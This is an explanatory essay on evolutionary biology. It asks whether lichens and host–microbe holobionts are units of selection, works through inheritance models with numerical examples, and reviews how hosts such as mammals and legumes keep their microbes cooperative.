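
A lichen could be an organism in Queller and Strassmann's sense without being a Darwinian individual, which must belong to a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Whether a lichen is a Darwinian individual depends on how it spreads.

| | Soredium or isidium | Spore without algae |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | One thallus | One or two fungi, and an alga from elsewhere |
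| Bottleneck | A small group of cells from both partners | One or a few fungal cells; the algae do not pass through it |
| Division between breeding and non-breeding parts | Weak | Clearer in the fungus, but the algae play no part in it |
| What the new lichen inherits from the parent thallus | The genes of both partners | Only fungal genes |

A lichen that spreads by packets is a reasonable candidate for reproducing as a unit. If a combination of fungus and alga copes well with drought, the packets carry that combination to new places, and it can become more common. Such a lichen scores in the middle on Godfrey-Smith's scale. Its bottleneck is narrow but contains many cells, rather like a strawberry runner, and much of the thallus may both feed the lichen and produce packets. Switching algae later would weaken the resemblance between parent and offspring but not erase it if most thalli kept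 their original main alga.

When the fungus in a lichen spreads by spores, the fungus and the alga reproduce separately, and the lichen as a whole does not reproduce. Andersson and colleagues disagree, because they count it as group reproduction when partners separate and reunite to form new groups of the same kind, which can gain adaptations. But if a lichen resists drought because of an unusual alga, its spores will not pass on that advantage. They can pass on fungal genes for attracting or keeping good algae, but that ability is an adaptation of the fungus rather than of the whole lichen.

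Sex also breaks up successful combinations, since a child inherits only half of each parent's genes, yet people are clear cases of Darwinian individuals. The difference is that both of a child's parents are human, while a spore's new alga may descend from cells that have lived on bare bark, outside any lichen, for many generations. Where only one suitable alga is available, a new lichen could still closely resemble its parent, but the resemblance would come from the surroundings and not from the parent.

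A biologist could draw a single family tree for a lichen population that spreads by soredia, with occasional corrections for partner switching. A population founded by spores would require separate trees for the fungi and the algae.

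## Does natural selection act on hosts and their microbes as units?

Like a lichen that grows from a spore, an animal or plant combines lineages with separate histories. It carries many species of microbe, some from its parents and some from its surroundings. Biologists agree that these microbes affect how well a host survives and reproduces, but disagree about whether natural selection can shape a host and its microbes together, as it shapes the genes within one animal.

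### From holobiont to hologenome

The German biologist Adolf Meyer-Abich used the word "holobiont" in 1943, in a theory that new kinds of organism arise when independent ones merge. The American biologist Lynn Margulis reintroduced it in 1991, apparently independently. At first it meant a host with a single inherited symbiont, according to *The Hologenome Concept* (Moran and Sloan, 2015). In 2002 Forest Rohwer and colleagues, who studied coral bacteria, extended it to a host with its whole community of microbes.

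Corals suited the idea that a host and its microbes form a unit, because reef-building corals house algae that can give them up to 95 per cent of the carbon compounds the algae make (Roughgarden, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017, *Holobionts as Units of Selection and a Model of Their Population Dynamics*). The microbiologist Eugene Rosenberg worked on a Mediterranean coral that had become resistant to a bacterium that once bleached it. Corals do not make antibodies, so his group suggested that the coral's other microbes had changed and now protected it. In 2008 he and Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg extended this reasoning to all animals and plants as the hologenome theory of evolution. The hologenome is the combined genes of a host and its microbes.

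*Reconstitution and Transmission of Gut Microbiomes and Their Genes between Generations* sets out the four principles of hologenome theory: all animals and plants carry diverse microbes; these microbes affect the fitness of the holobiont, often for the better; they pass from one generation to the next; and changes in either the host's genes or the microbes' genes can supply variation for evolution. A hologenome can change faster than a host's own genome because a resident microbe can multiply, a new one can arrive, or genes can move between species.

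Zilber-Rosenberg and Rosenberg concluded that biologists should regard the holobiont, with its hologenome, as "the unit of natural selection". This claim is much stronger than saying that microbes matter to their hosts, and it depends heavily on the third principle. In *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years*, they called that principle the most contentious of the four.

### The critics' case

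Moran and Sloan accept that hosts evolve in response to their microbes. But for selection on holobionts to be the main force, the microbes would also have to evolve in ways that benefit the whole. A bacterium that uses some of its resources to help its host may be outcompeted by a neighbour that puts everything into growth. The same problem arose when biologists suggested that grazing animals eat less than they could to save food for the herd. An animal that eats more than its share leaves more offspring, so restraint tends to disappear.

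Much of the evidence for joint evolution has other explanations. A host species often has a characteristic set of microbes, but so does a showerhead, because only a few of the bacteria in the water supply grow well there. Related hosts also tend to have similar microbes, a pattern called phylosymbiosis. This may be because microbial lineages stayed with their hosts as the hosts split into new species, or because related hosts have similar bodies that admit similar microbes from outside. In the second case, the microbes may never have evolved in response to a host. Two closely related species of *Hydra* kept different bacteria for more than 30 years in the same laboratory, but Roughgarden and colleagues acknowledge that parents could have passed the bacteria on or that each *Hydra* could have selected its own.

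A host's dependence on microbes is also weak evidence that selection acts on them as a unit. The guts of mice and zebrafish do not develop normally without bacteria. Moran and Sloan compare this with plants that use day length as a signal to flower. Animals can evolve to rely on any dependable part of their surroundings, and the bacteria need not have evolved to help.

When Brucker and Bordenstein crossed recently separated wasp species, the hybrid larvae died unless they were given antibiotics. Roughgarden and colleagues attribute the deaths to the breakdown of a combination of host and microbial genes that had adapted to each other. But the hybrids may have died because they were bad at controlling ordinary gut bacteria, which would not require the bacteria to have adapted to their hosts.

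The biologists Douglas and Werren argued in *Holes in the hologenome* (2016) that a host and its microbes can evolve as a unit only if the same host and microbial lineages stay together for many generations. Most microbes do not meet this condition because hosts acquire them from the environment or from unrelated hosts.

Both pairs of critics allow for exceptions. Moran and Sloan agree that selection has shaped some holobionts as wholes, including aphids with their inherited *Buchnera*. But even inherited microbes can have traits that help them spread without helping the host. *Wolbachia* bacteria protect some insects from viruses, yet they can also cause the insects to produce more daughters, which pass the bacteria on. Moran and Sloan therefore want biologists to assume that a host and its microbes have not evolved as a unit unless there is evidence that they have in a particular case.

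### The reply

In *Getting the Hologenome Concept Right* (2016), Theis, Dheilly and colleagues, including Zilber-Rosenberg and Rosenberg, replied that the critics had misrepresented the concept. They used "holobiont" as a structural term for a host and all its microbes, whether helpful or harmful, permanent or passing. In their account, the microbes need not be inherited or have evolved with the host, and the holobiont need not be the primary unit of selection, because selection can act at several levels at once. A selfish gene, for instance, can spread within a genome while selection also acts on the animal that carries it.

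This is a fair account of the broader concept, but the critics did not invent the stronger one. The 2008 paper called the holobiont "the unit", and Theis and colleagues admit that some of them had made inconsistent statements about cooperation and conflict. Under the structural definition, every host with its microbes is a holobiont, so calling something a holobiont gives no information about how it evolved.

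Theis (2018), in *Hologenomics*, distinguishes holobionts, which he says plainly exist, from the hologenome concept of evolution, which he treats as a hypothesis to test. The test must establish how faithfully host and microbial lineages stay together and how this affects fitness. Usage remains divided, though. The 2025 modelling paper *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations buffer the loss of host fitness under environmental change* says that "holobiont" generally means a joint unit on which selection can act. Douglas and Inkpen renewed the criticism in 2026.

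Supporters also compare microbes to genes. *Host Biology in Light of the Microbiome* likens the links between a host and its microbes to interactions between genes, and Theis and colleagues point out that sex separates genes that work well together, much as horizontal transmission separates hosts and microbes. The comparison is only partly successful because a host's microbes, like a lichen spore's new alga, may come from a source that the parents' success has not affected, such as soil or seawater.

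### How much of the gain do offspring inherit?

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Half the hosts in a large population carry a helpful strain of bacteria, and carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than other hosts. The share of the next generation with a carrier for a parent is

(0.5 × 1.1) / (0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.55 / 1.05 ≈ 0.524.

This example assumes, for simplicity, that each host has one parent. Selection among hosts has raised the strain's frequency by about 0.024. If all the carriers' offspring inherit the strain and no host acquires it any other way, the whole gain passes to the next generation.

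Now suppose that only 10 per cent of carriers' offspring inherit the strain, and that each newborn that doesn't inherit it has a 50 per cent chance of acquiring it from the surroundings. About 5.2 per cent of newborns inherit the strain and half of the remaining 94.8 per cent acquire it, so about 52.6 per cent carry it.

Nearly all of this even bigger increase would happen without selection. If carriers had no advantage, 0.05 of the newborns would inherit the strain and 0.475 would acquire it, for a total of 0.525. Selection adds only about 0.001 to that total.

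The difference grows over time. With perfect inheritance, more than 99 per cent of hosts would carry the strain after 50 generations, but with the weaker inheritance its frequency would level off at about 0.528, compared with 0.526 if it gave no advantage. Under weaker inheritance, most offspring would also lose any good match between their parent's genes and its bacteria, so selection could not easily build up jointly adapted sets. *Extended genomes* (Hurst 2017) makes the general point that a microbe's success becomes less closely tied to its host's when the microbe does not pass directly from parent to offspring.

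The result also depends on where the other newborns get the strain. The calculation fixes their chance of getting it at 0.5 regardless of how well the carriers do, which might be realistic for a strain that lives mostly in soil. But if all the bacteria in the surroundings come from hosts, and successful hosts release more of them, the carriers' success also raises that chance.

| How newborns get the strain | Gain from selection that reaches them |
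|---|---|
| Always from their own parent | 0.024 |
| 10 per cent of carriers' offspring from their parent, the rest from a source that hosts do not affect | 0.001 |
| All from a source that hosts do not affect | 0 |
| All from a pool, half of it supplied by hosts in proportion to their success | 0.012 |
| All from a pool supplied entirely by hosts in proportion to their success | 0.024 |

The critics are therefore right that weak inheritance can eliminate nearly all the effect of selection on hosts. But that effect can last even when newborns get microbes from sources other than their own parents.

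### Four meanings of "unit of selection"

Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "unit of selection", which the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd divides into four senses. She, Roughgarden and their co-authors applied these senses to holobionts in the 2017 paper.

An interactor is something that interacts with its environment as a whole, in a way that affects how many offspring it leaves. The stinkbug *Riptortus pedestris* swallows soil bacteria when young, and some strains break down an insecticide. A bug with one of these strains is more likely to survive spraying. The bug and its bacteria together are therefore an interactor, even though each generation gets its bacteria from the soil.

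A reproducer makes new things of its own kind partly out of its own material. Holobionts differ greatly in how far they do this. A few corals, such as *Porites cylindrica*, put algae into their eggs, but most reef-building corals take up their algae from the sea. Humans are in between. In one study that Roughgarden and colleagues cite, at least 72 per cent of the genetic markers that identified a mother's gut strains were also found in her newborn. Most of the mother's strains were still in the child a year later, but new strains had also appeared, possibly from outside.

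Roughgarden and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this sense. They argue that holobionts can reproduce through any mixture of vertical and horizontal transmission, but they write that a holobiont is not a replicator unless most of its microbes are residents passed on by hosts. The second statement is easier to defend, because a shared pool of microbes can pass on the effects of selection without giving any new holobiont a particular parent.

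The beneficiary is whatever gains from selection in the long run. Richard Dawkins argued that genes are the beneficiaries, since bodies die while copies of genes persist. The pairing of a particular squid with its luminous bacteria also ends when the squid dies, and the two lineages continue separately. A holobiont is a better candidate for beneficiary if neither lineage can continue without the other.

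A manifestor of adaptation is a whole with a trait that selection has shaped to solve a problem for that whole. Roughgarden and colleagues' most striking example is the mammalian placenta, which needs a protein whose gene came from a virus. But that gene is now in the mammals' own chromosomes and is inherited like their other genes, so the placenta can equally be an adaptation of the mammal. Aphids and *Buchnera* are a stronger example, because both have features that serve the partnership.

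| Sense | Holobionts that meet it |
|---|---|
| Interactor | Many, including stinkbugs with bacteria from the soil |
| Reproducer | Those that pass on most of their microbes; humans do so in part |
| Beneficiary | At most those whose lineages depend on staying together |
| Manifestor of adaptation | Some with inherited partners; others need evidence case by case |

The originators' 2018 review quotes Lloyd as saying that the holobiont is a unit of selection in all four senses. That may be true of some holobionts, but the fact that microbes affect fitness does not show that it is true of all of them. Lloyd also warns in the 2017 paper that an interactor need not have any adaptations of its own.

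### Roughgarden's shared pool

Roughgarden (2020), in *Holobiont Evolution*, used a mathematical model to ask whether selection on holobionts needs vertical transmission. In the model, all the hosts have the same genes, and all the microbes belong to one strain without genetic variation. The hosts differ only in how many microbes they carry. Hosts with more microbes leave more offspring if the strain is helpful and fewer if it is a parasite.

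In the vertical version, a small fraction of the microbes, *m*, first leave their hosts, which then share them out equally. A host that had *n* microbes now has

*n*′ = (1 − *m*)*n* + *m* × (average number per host).

If *m* is 0.1 and the average is 50, a host with 80 microbes falls to 77 and a host with 20 rises to 23. Mixing makes hosts more alike, so selection has less variation to act on. Next, the microbes multiply inside each host up to a limit. Finally, the hosts reproduce, and each offspring starts with as many microbes as its parent has.

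In the horizontal version, the hosts release all their microbes into one pool, and each young host picks up a random number of them, which keeps the hosts different from one another. The average is the number of microbes in the pool divided by the number of young hosts.

Helpful microbes became more numerous in both versions, and parasites became rarer unless they multiplied fast enough to overcome selection. This happens in the horizontal version because hosts with many helpful microbes reproduce more and add those microbes to the pool that all young hosts draw from. Roughgarden calls this collective inheritance, since the young inherit from the parents' generation as a whole. In a 2023 paper, also called *Holobiont Evolution*, Roughgarden compares the pool of microbes to the pool of eggs and sperm from which a new generation draws its genes.

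The pool in this model contains only microbes that came from hosts. If most of the microbes lived freely in the sea, the hosts' success would hardly change the pool. The model also tracks only numbers, so it cannot show a host and its microbes becoming better suited to each other. Roughgarden concludes that selection on holobionts is plausible, but leaves open whether it matters more than ordinary coevolution between separate species.

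### When helping is costly

The strain in the inheritance example helps its host without any disadvantage to itself, and so do the helpful microbes in Roughgarden's model. Van Vliet and Doebeli (2019), in *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution*, studied microbes that grow more slowly because they help their hosts. These helpers become a smaller share of the microbes inside each host, but hosts with more helpers leave more offspring.

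Selection among hosts can preserve microbes that help their host at the expense of their own reproduction, but only if offspring end up with microbes like their parents'. This resemblance fades as microbes compete within a host and move between hosts. Van Vliet and Doebeli found that such helpers can persist if vertical transmission (from parent to offspring) is stronger than horizontal transmission (between hosts) and if hosts reproduce quickly relative to how fast the helpers decline within them.

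A hypothetical example shows why the host's generation time matters. Suppose helpful microbes make up half of a host's microbes at birth, and their numbers fall by 1 per cent relative to the other microbes in each microbial generation. Their share drops to 27 per cent after 100 microbial generations and to almost nothing after 1,000. A host that reproduces after 1,000 microbial generations therefore has hardly any to pass on, even if transmission is perfect.

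Van Vliet and Doebeli objected that Roughgarden's model, then a preprint, could not address this problem because it left out differences in the kinds of microbe a host carries. Roughgarden replied that the model was about transmission, not conflicts between microbes and hosts, and that van Vliet and Doebeli's conclusion applied only to the version with vertical transmission. Both points are reasonable, but help that lowers a microbe's own fitness is the harder test of whether a holobiont evolves as a unit, because a strain that helps without losing fitness has no conflict with its host for selection to overcome.

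Help that lowers a microbe's own reproduction is unlikely to persist as well when hosts draw their microbes from a shared pool as it does under vertical transmission. When helpers make their host successful, the other microbes in that host also enter the pool in greater numbers. By Hamilton's rule, much depends on how many cells start each new microbiome. If only a few do, a helper's neighbours are mostly its clones, so its help mostly benefits copies of its own genes.

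### Sorting microbes by where they came from

Animal breeders use the amount of inherited variation in a trait to predict how much it will change under selection. Week, Ralph and colleagues (2025) extended this method to microbes in *Quantitative Genetics of Microbiome Mediated Traits*, sorting the microbes by ancestry. Lineal microbes descend from microbes in the host's parents, non-lineal microbes descend from microbes in other hosts but not in the parents, and external microbes have ancestors that never lived in another host.

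Their equation is

change in the average trait = (*G* + *M* + *C*) × *β*,

where *G* is the variation due to the separate effects of host genes, and *M* is the corresponding variation due to microbes that carry the effects of selection into the next generation. *C* allows for host genes and those microbes occurring together more or less often than expected by chance, and *β* is how steeply fitness rises with the trait.

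*M* always includes the contribution of lineal microbes and never that of external ones. Non-lineal microbes count if they come from hosts that survived selection, but not if they come equally from all the hosts alive before it. Suppose *G* is 4, *C* is 0 and *β* is 0.1, and that lineal, non-lineal and external microbes contribute variation of 1, 2 and 3. Host genes alone would change the trait by 0.4, and lineal microbes would raise this to 0.5. Non-lineal microbes from the survivors would raise it to 0.7. Including the external microbes as well would give an incorrect prediction of 1.0.

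Week and colleagues checked the equation by simulating hosts with 100 gene positions and 300 kinds of microbe, 100 from each source. Predictions that included only the right microbes matched the simulated changes on average. For simplicity, each kind of microbe had a single source, whereas real ones may have all three. The equation also tracks a host trait, so it cannot show that the microbes evolved to help. For example, a host population might become healthier just because a parasite had become rarer.

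In these models, selection on hosts has lasting effects through microbes only if successful hosts supply more than their share of the next generation's microbes. Direct inheritance is one way to do this, but Roughgarden's model and Week and colleagues' framework show that there are others. In van Vliet and Doebeli's model, the conditions are much stricter when helping the host reduces a microbe's own reproduction.

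### What to measure

To decide whether selection acts on a particular host and its microbes as a unit, researchers first need to trace strains, since a parent and its offspring can get the same species of bacteria from different sources. They need to know what share of a young host's microbes came from its parents, from other hosts and from the environment, and whether the other hosts that supplied microbes were the successful ones. Even direct inheritance is only part of the evidence. *Broadcast Spawning Coral Mussismilia hispida Can Vertically Transfer its Associated Bacterial Core* reports that a coral passes on some of its bacteria, but notes that this is not enough to assume that the coral and bacteria evolved together.

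Next, researchers should measure how the microbes affect host reproduction, for example by giving different microbes to genetically identical hosts. They can also compare how fast helpful and unhelpful strains grow inside the same host to find out whether helping the host slows a microbe's growth.

Week, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Evolutionary Theory to Understand Host-Microbiome Evolution*, suggest dividing the change in a host trait into *S* + *T*. *S* is the effect of some hosts leaving more offspring than others, and *T* is the average difference between parents and their mature offspring. If *S* is 2 but the trait increases by only 0.5, *T* is −1.5, which cancels most of the gain from *S*. They interpret *T* as selection within hosts, but offspring may also differ from their parents because they picked up other microbes, so a negative *T* does not prove that selfish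 strains took over.

A 2025 experiment by Suzuki and colleagues, summarised in the Ley Lab's *New publication*, shows that a microbiome can respond to selection without changes in the host's genes. The researchers kept the genes of their mice fixed and selected only the gut microbes, and the behaviour of the mice changed over several generations. Because the researchers chose which microbes to pass on, the experiment does not show how often mice would pass on such differences without intervention.

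For the stinkbug, evidence from the soil would decide the question. If the bugs that survive insecticide spraying release enough of their bacteria to restock the soil, their success can affect which bacteria the next generation picks up. If the insecticide makes those bacteria more common by feeding the strains that can break it down, young bugs will find more of them regardless of how well their parents did.

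## What keeps a host's microbes cooperative?

In van Vliet and Doebeli's model, microbes that grow more slowly because they help their host rarely persist when each host lives through many microbial generations. Yet most of the microbes in a healthy human body are useful or at least harmless. In *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash*, Foster, Schluter and colleagues (2017) attribute this mainly to hosts. They argue that microbes evolve to compete with one another, while hosts evolve ways to favour the useful ones.

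Even a slight handicap matters in this competition. Foster and colleagues reproduce a simulation of two strains on the gut lining in which one strain grew 1 per cent faster and displaced the other within a few days.

Hosts are better placed than microbes to control the partnership. A strain that shares the gut with hundreds or thousands of others has little effect on the host's survival, and its rivals share any benefit. The host can influence all of them and gains from any improvement. Where few microbes compete, a microbe can control its host. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* makes an infected ant climb into the forest canopy and bite down on a plant, then kills the ant and spreads its spores from there.

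Foster and colleagues suggest telling such cases apart by deleting the gene for a trait that affects the host and letting the mutant compete with the original strain. If the trait manipulates the host but uses energy the microbe could put into growth, the mutant should win. If the host controls its microbes, a mutant that no longer helps should lose, either because the host favours helpers or because the trait is useful in competition. For example, mutants that do not glow lose out in the light organ of the bobtail squid.

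### How hosts favour some microbes

In *Host control of the microbiome*, Wilde, Slack and Foster (2024) count a host trait as control only if it evolved at least partly to suppress harmful microbes or to increase the benefits from other microbes. The contractions that move food through the gut probably evolved for digestion, so they do not count as control, but their sudden speeding up during an infection does.

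| Means of control | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding | The host supplies food that only some microbes can use | Breast milk contains sugars that babies cannot digest but certain gut bacteria can |
| Adhesion | The host holds microbes in place or makes them clump | The antibody IgA sticks bacteria together so that the gut sweeps them out, but it may also anchor some in the mucus |
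| Secretion | The host releases acids or antimicrobial proteins | When mice lack one such protein, bacteria move closer to the gut wall |
| Expulsion | The host flushes microbes out | Diarrhoea can remove most of the gut's microbes, including useful ones |
| Immune attack | Receptors detect parts of microbes and set off a defence | White blood cells enter an inflamed gut, where they trap and kill bacteria |

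Hosts can also change what microbes do without changing which ones are present. The cells lining the human colon use up oxygen, so bacteria there have to ferment their food, and their waste products contain energy the host can use. Mice raised without microbes have similarly low oxygen in their guts, which indicates that the host removes most of it.

Experiments on the immune system have given mixed results. Many studies that removed one immune component from mice found no detectable change in the microbiome, but some that compared littermates found clear effects. Wilde and colleagues also acknowledge that biologists do not fully understand how a host controls so many kinds of microbe at once.

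*Experimental evolution of a mammalian holobiont* (2025) reports that bank voles bred for their ability to live on plant food evolved distinct gut bacteria. Evolution in a host can therefore change its microbiome, but this could happen through a change in appetite or digestion, without any trait that evolved to control microbes.

Legumes provide more direct evidence that hosts can make microbes evolve to be more helpful. They favour the more cooperative rhizobia, the nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their root swellings. The Molecular Ecologist's *Hosts select symbionts for greater mutual benefit an evolutionary experiment shows* (2020) describes how Batstone and colleagues let rhizobia evolve with five genetic lines of a legume. The bacteria became more beneficial on four of the five, and on some lines the more beneficial strain took over completely within three generations. *Inhibition of rhizobial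 cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025) reports that the plant represses symbiotic functions and activates its defences when the bacteria fix no nitrogen.

### One strain or ten

Sharp and Foster (2022), in *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes*, used a mathematical model to test whether mutual benefit could maintain cooperation without host control. In the model, a host spends a share *a* of its resources on its microbes, and a microbe spends a share *b* of its own on the host. New hosts get most of their microbes from the previous generation of hosts, in proportion to how common each type was there. In the standard runs, about 5 per cent come from the environment, where most microbes help very little. Far fewer arrive during the host's life.

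In this model, relatedness (*R*) applies to cells of the same species within one host. *R* is 1 when the species has a single strain in the host and 0.1 when it has ten equally common strains. With a single strain, if one cell helps the host, all of them do, so they share both the burden and the benefit. If only one of ten strains helps, a tenth of the cells bear the burden and all of them benefit.

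With no host control, and one microbial generation per host generation, a microbe's fitness is

1 − *b* + *xya*[*Rb* + (1 − *R*)*b̄*],

where *b̄* is the average help that microbes give, *x* is how much the host gains from help, and *y* is how much microbes gain from the host. The first part, 1 − *b*, is what the microbe keeps for itself. The rest is what comes back through the host.

Sharp and Foster usually set *x* and *y* to 2. Each unit of help then takes 1 from the microbe and returns 4*aR*, so helping benefits the microbe only if *aR* is more than a quarter. With one strain, the host has to devote over a quarter of its resources to its microbes. With ten strains, it would have to devote more than two and a half times its resources, so help cannot evolve. With larger benefits, ten strains could evolve to help if the host devoted half its resources to them and *xy* exceeded 20.

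Cooperation is even harder to maintain when hosts live long. A human generation lasts about 30 years, which is roughly 11,000 microbial generations even if bacteria divide only once a day. In the model, microbes compete only on growth during a host's lifetime, so those that help the host least grow fastest. As help declines, hosts gain less from supporting their microbes, and cooperation collapses on both sides.

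This happens even when one strain founds the microbiome, because the model assumes that mutation and new arrivals always supply some less helpful cells. Estimates of relatedness within species in the human gut are fairly high, so in this model the length of human life is a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the number of competing strains.

### Adding control, then letting microbes escape

Sharp and Foster then allowed hosts to evolve control, which gives more helpful microbes an advantage over less helpful ones. Control reduces the host's fitness and slightly harms all the microbes, but cooperation still returned under a wide range of conditions.

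In the earlier example, a loss of 1 per cent per generation cut the helpful microbes' share from half to 27 per cent in 100 generations. If control turned that loss into a gain of 1 per cent, their share would rise to 73 per cent over the same period, so many microbial generations would benefit the host.

In the model, host control did not always last. When no microbes arrived from outside, control made all the residents cooperative, and hosts then gained nothing by spending resources on it. Control disappeared, and then cooperation did too. A steady supply of unhelpful microbes therefore helps to preserve the defences against them, and adding dangerous pathogens to the model strengthened selection for control. The model has to start with some cooperation on both sides, so it explains the growth and persistence of cooperation better than its origin.

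A host that cannot detect help directly may respond instead to a trait that usually accompanies it. Sharp and Foster tested what happens when evolution can break the link between the trait and the help. Microbes soon kept the trait while helping less, so the host's control no longer picked out the helpful ones, and cooperation collapsed again. It recovered when the researchers restored the link. Lasting control therefore needs a target that microbes cannot easily fake. Legumes that respond to the nitrogen they receive have such a target, because they are measuring the help directly.

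### Flagella and butyrate

Sharp and Foster tested these predictions on real bacteria by looking at flagella, the whip-like threads many bacteria use to swim. Flagella help bacteria stay in the gut, but also help them reach and breach its lining. If hosts suppress swimming bacteria, bacteria that live in hosts should lose their flagella more often than other bacteria.

The researchers used a family tree of 3,833 bacterial strains, 1,262 from hosts and 2,571 from the environment, to estimate how quickly lineages had lost flagella. They then checked a larger collection of 13,757 types. They also tested a helpful trait, the ability of some gut bacteria to make butyrate, a fatty acid that feeds colon cells and reduces inflammation. Host control should make the loss of this ability rarer.

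The table gives the log Bayes factor for each comparison, a measure of how much better the data fit a model with different rates of loss than one with equal rates. Values above 2 count as significant evidence, above 5 as strong and above 10 as very strong.

| Result | Bacteria compared | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Faster loss of flagella in hosts than in the environment | 3,833 strains | Above 2 |
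| The same comparison in the larger collection | 13,757 types | 15.02 |
| Faster loss of flagella in vertebrates than in invertebrates | 3,333 types | 6.14 |
| Slower loss of butyrate production in vertebrates than elsewhere | The first collection | 36.17 |
| Slower loss of butyrate production in mammals than elsewhere | The first collection | 33.42 |

In the first collection, flagella appeared or disappeared an estimated 441 times, so these patterns do not rest on a few unusual lineages. But a correlation across genomes cannot show what caused the changes, and a host differs from soil or water in many ways besides having an immune system. Sharp and Foster answer that flagella are useful in the gut, so without host control bacteria should tend to keep them. This argument is good for the mammals and zebrafish in which researchers have tested it, but the database covers bacteria from all kinds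 of animals.

The butyrate result may have a simpler explanation. Bacteria make butyrate when they ferment food without oxygen, so an airless gut could preserve the genes for it even if hosts did nothing to reward butyrate itself. Sharp and Foster count the lack of oxygen as a form of control, but the genomes cannot show that the airless gut evolved for that purpose. The comparison of vertebrates and invertebrates is also ambiguous, because vertebrates have more elaborate defences against flagella but also tend to live longer, and the model predicts that either difference would speed up the loss.

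Experiments on the receptor TLR5 strengthen the case for control. Vertebrates use it to detect flagellin, the protein that forms most of a flagellum. Mice that lack the receptor have more detectable flagellin in their microbiomes. *Maternal–Fetal Exposome and Early-Life Microbiota–Pattern Recognition Receptors Signaling in Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2026) adds that, in newborn mice, TLR5 regulates colonisation by bacteria with flagella and can affect the microbiome beyond weaning. These experiments do not show that the same happens in human infants.

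### Can bacteria hide their flagella?

TLR5 seems to recognise a part of flagellin that bacteria cannot easily change. Sharp and Foster compared flagellin from 1,761 strains of 12 gut species, half usually harmless and half major pathogens. TLR5 should recognise 11 of these species. Four positions in the protein are especially important for TLR5 binding. Among 1,535 strains of those 11 species, only one differed from its species' usual sequence at any of these positions. Most changes in this region also impair bacterial swimming.

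*Helicobacter pylori*, which lives in the stomach, was the exception among the 12 species. It differs at three of the four positions, and TLR5 does not recognise it. Other mutations have restored its ability to swim, so escaping recognition by TLR5 is possible but takes several mutations.

*Balancing harm and harmony* (2025) describes another way some bacteria escape. Their "silent" flagellins bind firmly to TLR5 but barely activate it. The flagellin of the gut bacterium *Roseburia hominis* lacks a site needed for full activation. That site is in a different part of the protein from where TLR5 binds firmly, so a search limited to the firm-binding region would miss the change. The review presents silent flagellins as a way to avoid needless inflammation, which may also benefit the host. But a bacterium that gives the host nothing in return could avoid activating TLR5 in the same way.

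Wilde and colleagues describe how the pathogen *Salmonella enterica* exploits the host's control of its microbes. It provokes severe inflammation, which kills many of its own cells along with the resident bacteria. The surviving *Salmonella* then outgrow the residents by using chemicals that the inflammation produces.

### Help as a by-product

Hosts don't need to police every useful microbe. Butyrate, for example, is a waste product, and bacteria that live outside hosts make it too. Foster and colleagues suggest that hosts first benefited from it by chance and later evolved to encourage its production. Protection against infection may have begun similarly, since a bacterium that defends its place in the gut against rivals will also keep out some pathogens.

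Fruit flies provide a possible example. Henry, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Microbial solutions to dietary stress*, studied flies that had evolved on a high-sugar diet for about 150 generations. This diet makes uric acid build up to harmful levels, and the flies' most common bacterium had genes for breaking it down. Flies that received bacteria transplanted from other groups could benefit, but they laid fewer eggs when the bacteria did not match their own evolutionary history. The bacterium may just be feeding itself, so its usefulness does not show that it evolved to help, a distinction that matters under Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism.

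Some theorists think that biologists exaggerate the threat from cheats. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) simulates plants and root fungi that exchange resources. In many simulated situations, neither partner could benefit by changing what it traded in a way that harmed the other. Models in which giving always harms the giver cannot produce this result.

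*An eco-evolutionary consumer-resource theory of host-microbe symbioses* (Martignoni, Bordenstein and colleagues, 2026) models a symbiosis in which helping the host burdens the microbes and the host does not control them. Plants feed all root fungi equally, so fungi that give less in return have an advantage. As these fungi spread, the plants become scarcer, which reduces the advantage of giving little. Helpful and unhelpful fungi then coexist, as long as they keep producing new variants. Without new variants, the unhelpful fungi take over and the system can collapse.

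This is a real alternative to control, but it depends on how variation arises. In the model, small changes are as likely to increase help as to reduce it, whereas real mutations may be more likely to break a useful function than to improve it. The model also treats the hosts as one mass of living material, so it leaves out the thousands of microbial generations inside a single host that do so much to undermine cooperation in Sharp and Foster's model.

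### What control costs

Between 5 and 10 per cent of people carry a non-working version of the TLR5 gene. They are more prone to some infections but less prone to autoimmune disease, so a working TLR5 receptor may also have drawbacks.

A host's control of its microbes can also compete with its other defences. In *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024), researchers grew pea plants with two strains of rhizobia, only one of which fixed nitrogen. In plants without aphids, the non-fixing strain occupied less space than the other in root swellings that contained both. In plants that aphids had attacked for three days, the researchers found no such difference two weeks later. The plants' response to the insects may have interfered with their control of the bacteria.

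Feeding microbes uses energy that a host could spend on itself. In *Models of microbiome evolution incorporating host resource provisioning*, Xiao, Li and Rodrigo (2025) found that one condition for hosts to evolve such feeding is that parents supply a high percentage of their offspring's microbes. This is probably because more of the benefit then goes to their offspring instead of to unrelated hosts.

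Even a host with excellent control over its microbes can select only among those that reach it, and chance affects which ones arrive (Sarkar 2026).

### Evolution inside one host

Microbes can adapt substantially within a host's lifetime. In *Evolution of Escherichia coli strains under competent or compromised adaptive immunity*, Ameline, Seixas and colleagues (2025) gave two strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to 12 mice raised without microbes, six with normal immune systems and six that could not make antibodies. The bacteria went through about 19 generations a day in the normal mice, or some 3,000 in 160 days.

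In both groups of mice, the bacteria evolved to use particular sugars more effectively, as one would expect if competition for food drives much of their evolution. But mutations in genes that regulate the stress response spread only in the normal mice, and only in the more common strain. Bacteria with these mutations were better at surviving exposure to hydrogen peroxide.

The researchers also disabled one of these genes, *rssB*, and put the altered bacteria into normal mice alongside unaltered bacteria. The altered bacteria declined at first and should have vanished after about eight days, but they persisted as the level of IgA rose. The timing suggests that antibodies gave them an advantage, although the researchers have not yet repeated the experiment in mice that lack only IgA. If antibodies did help them, the immune system selected for hardier bacteria rather than more helpful ones.

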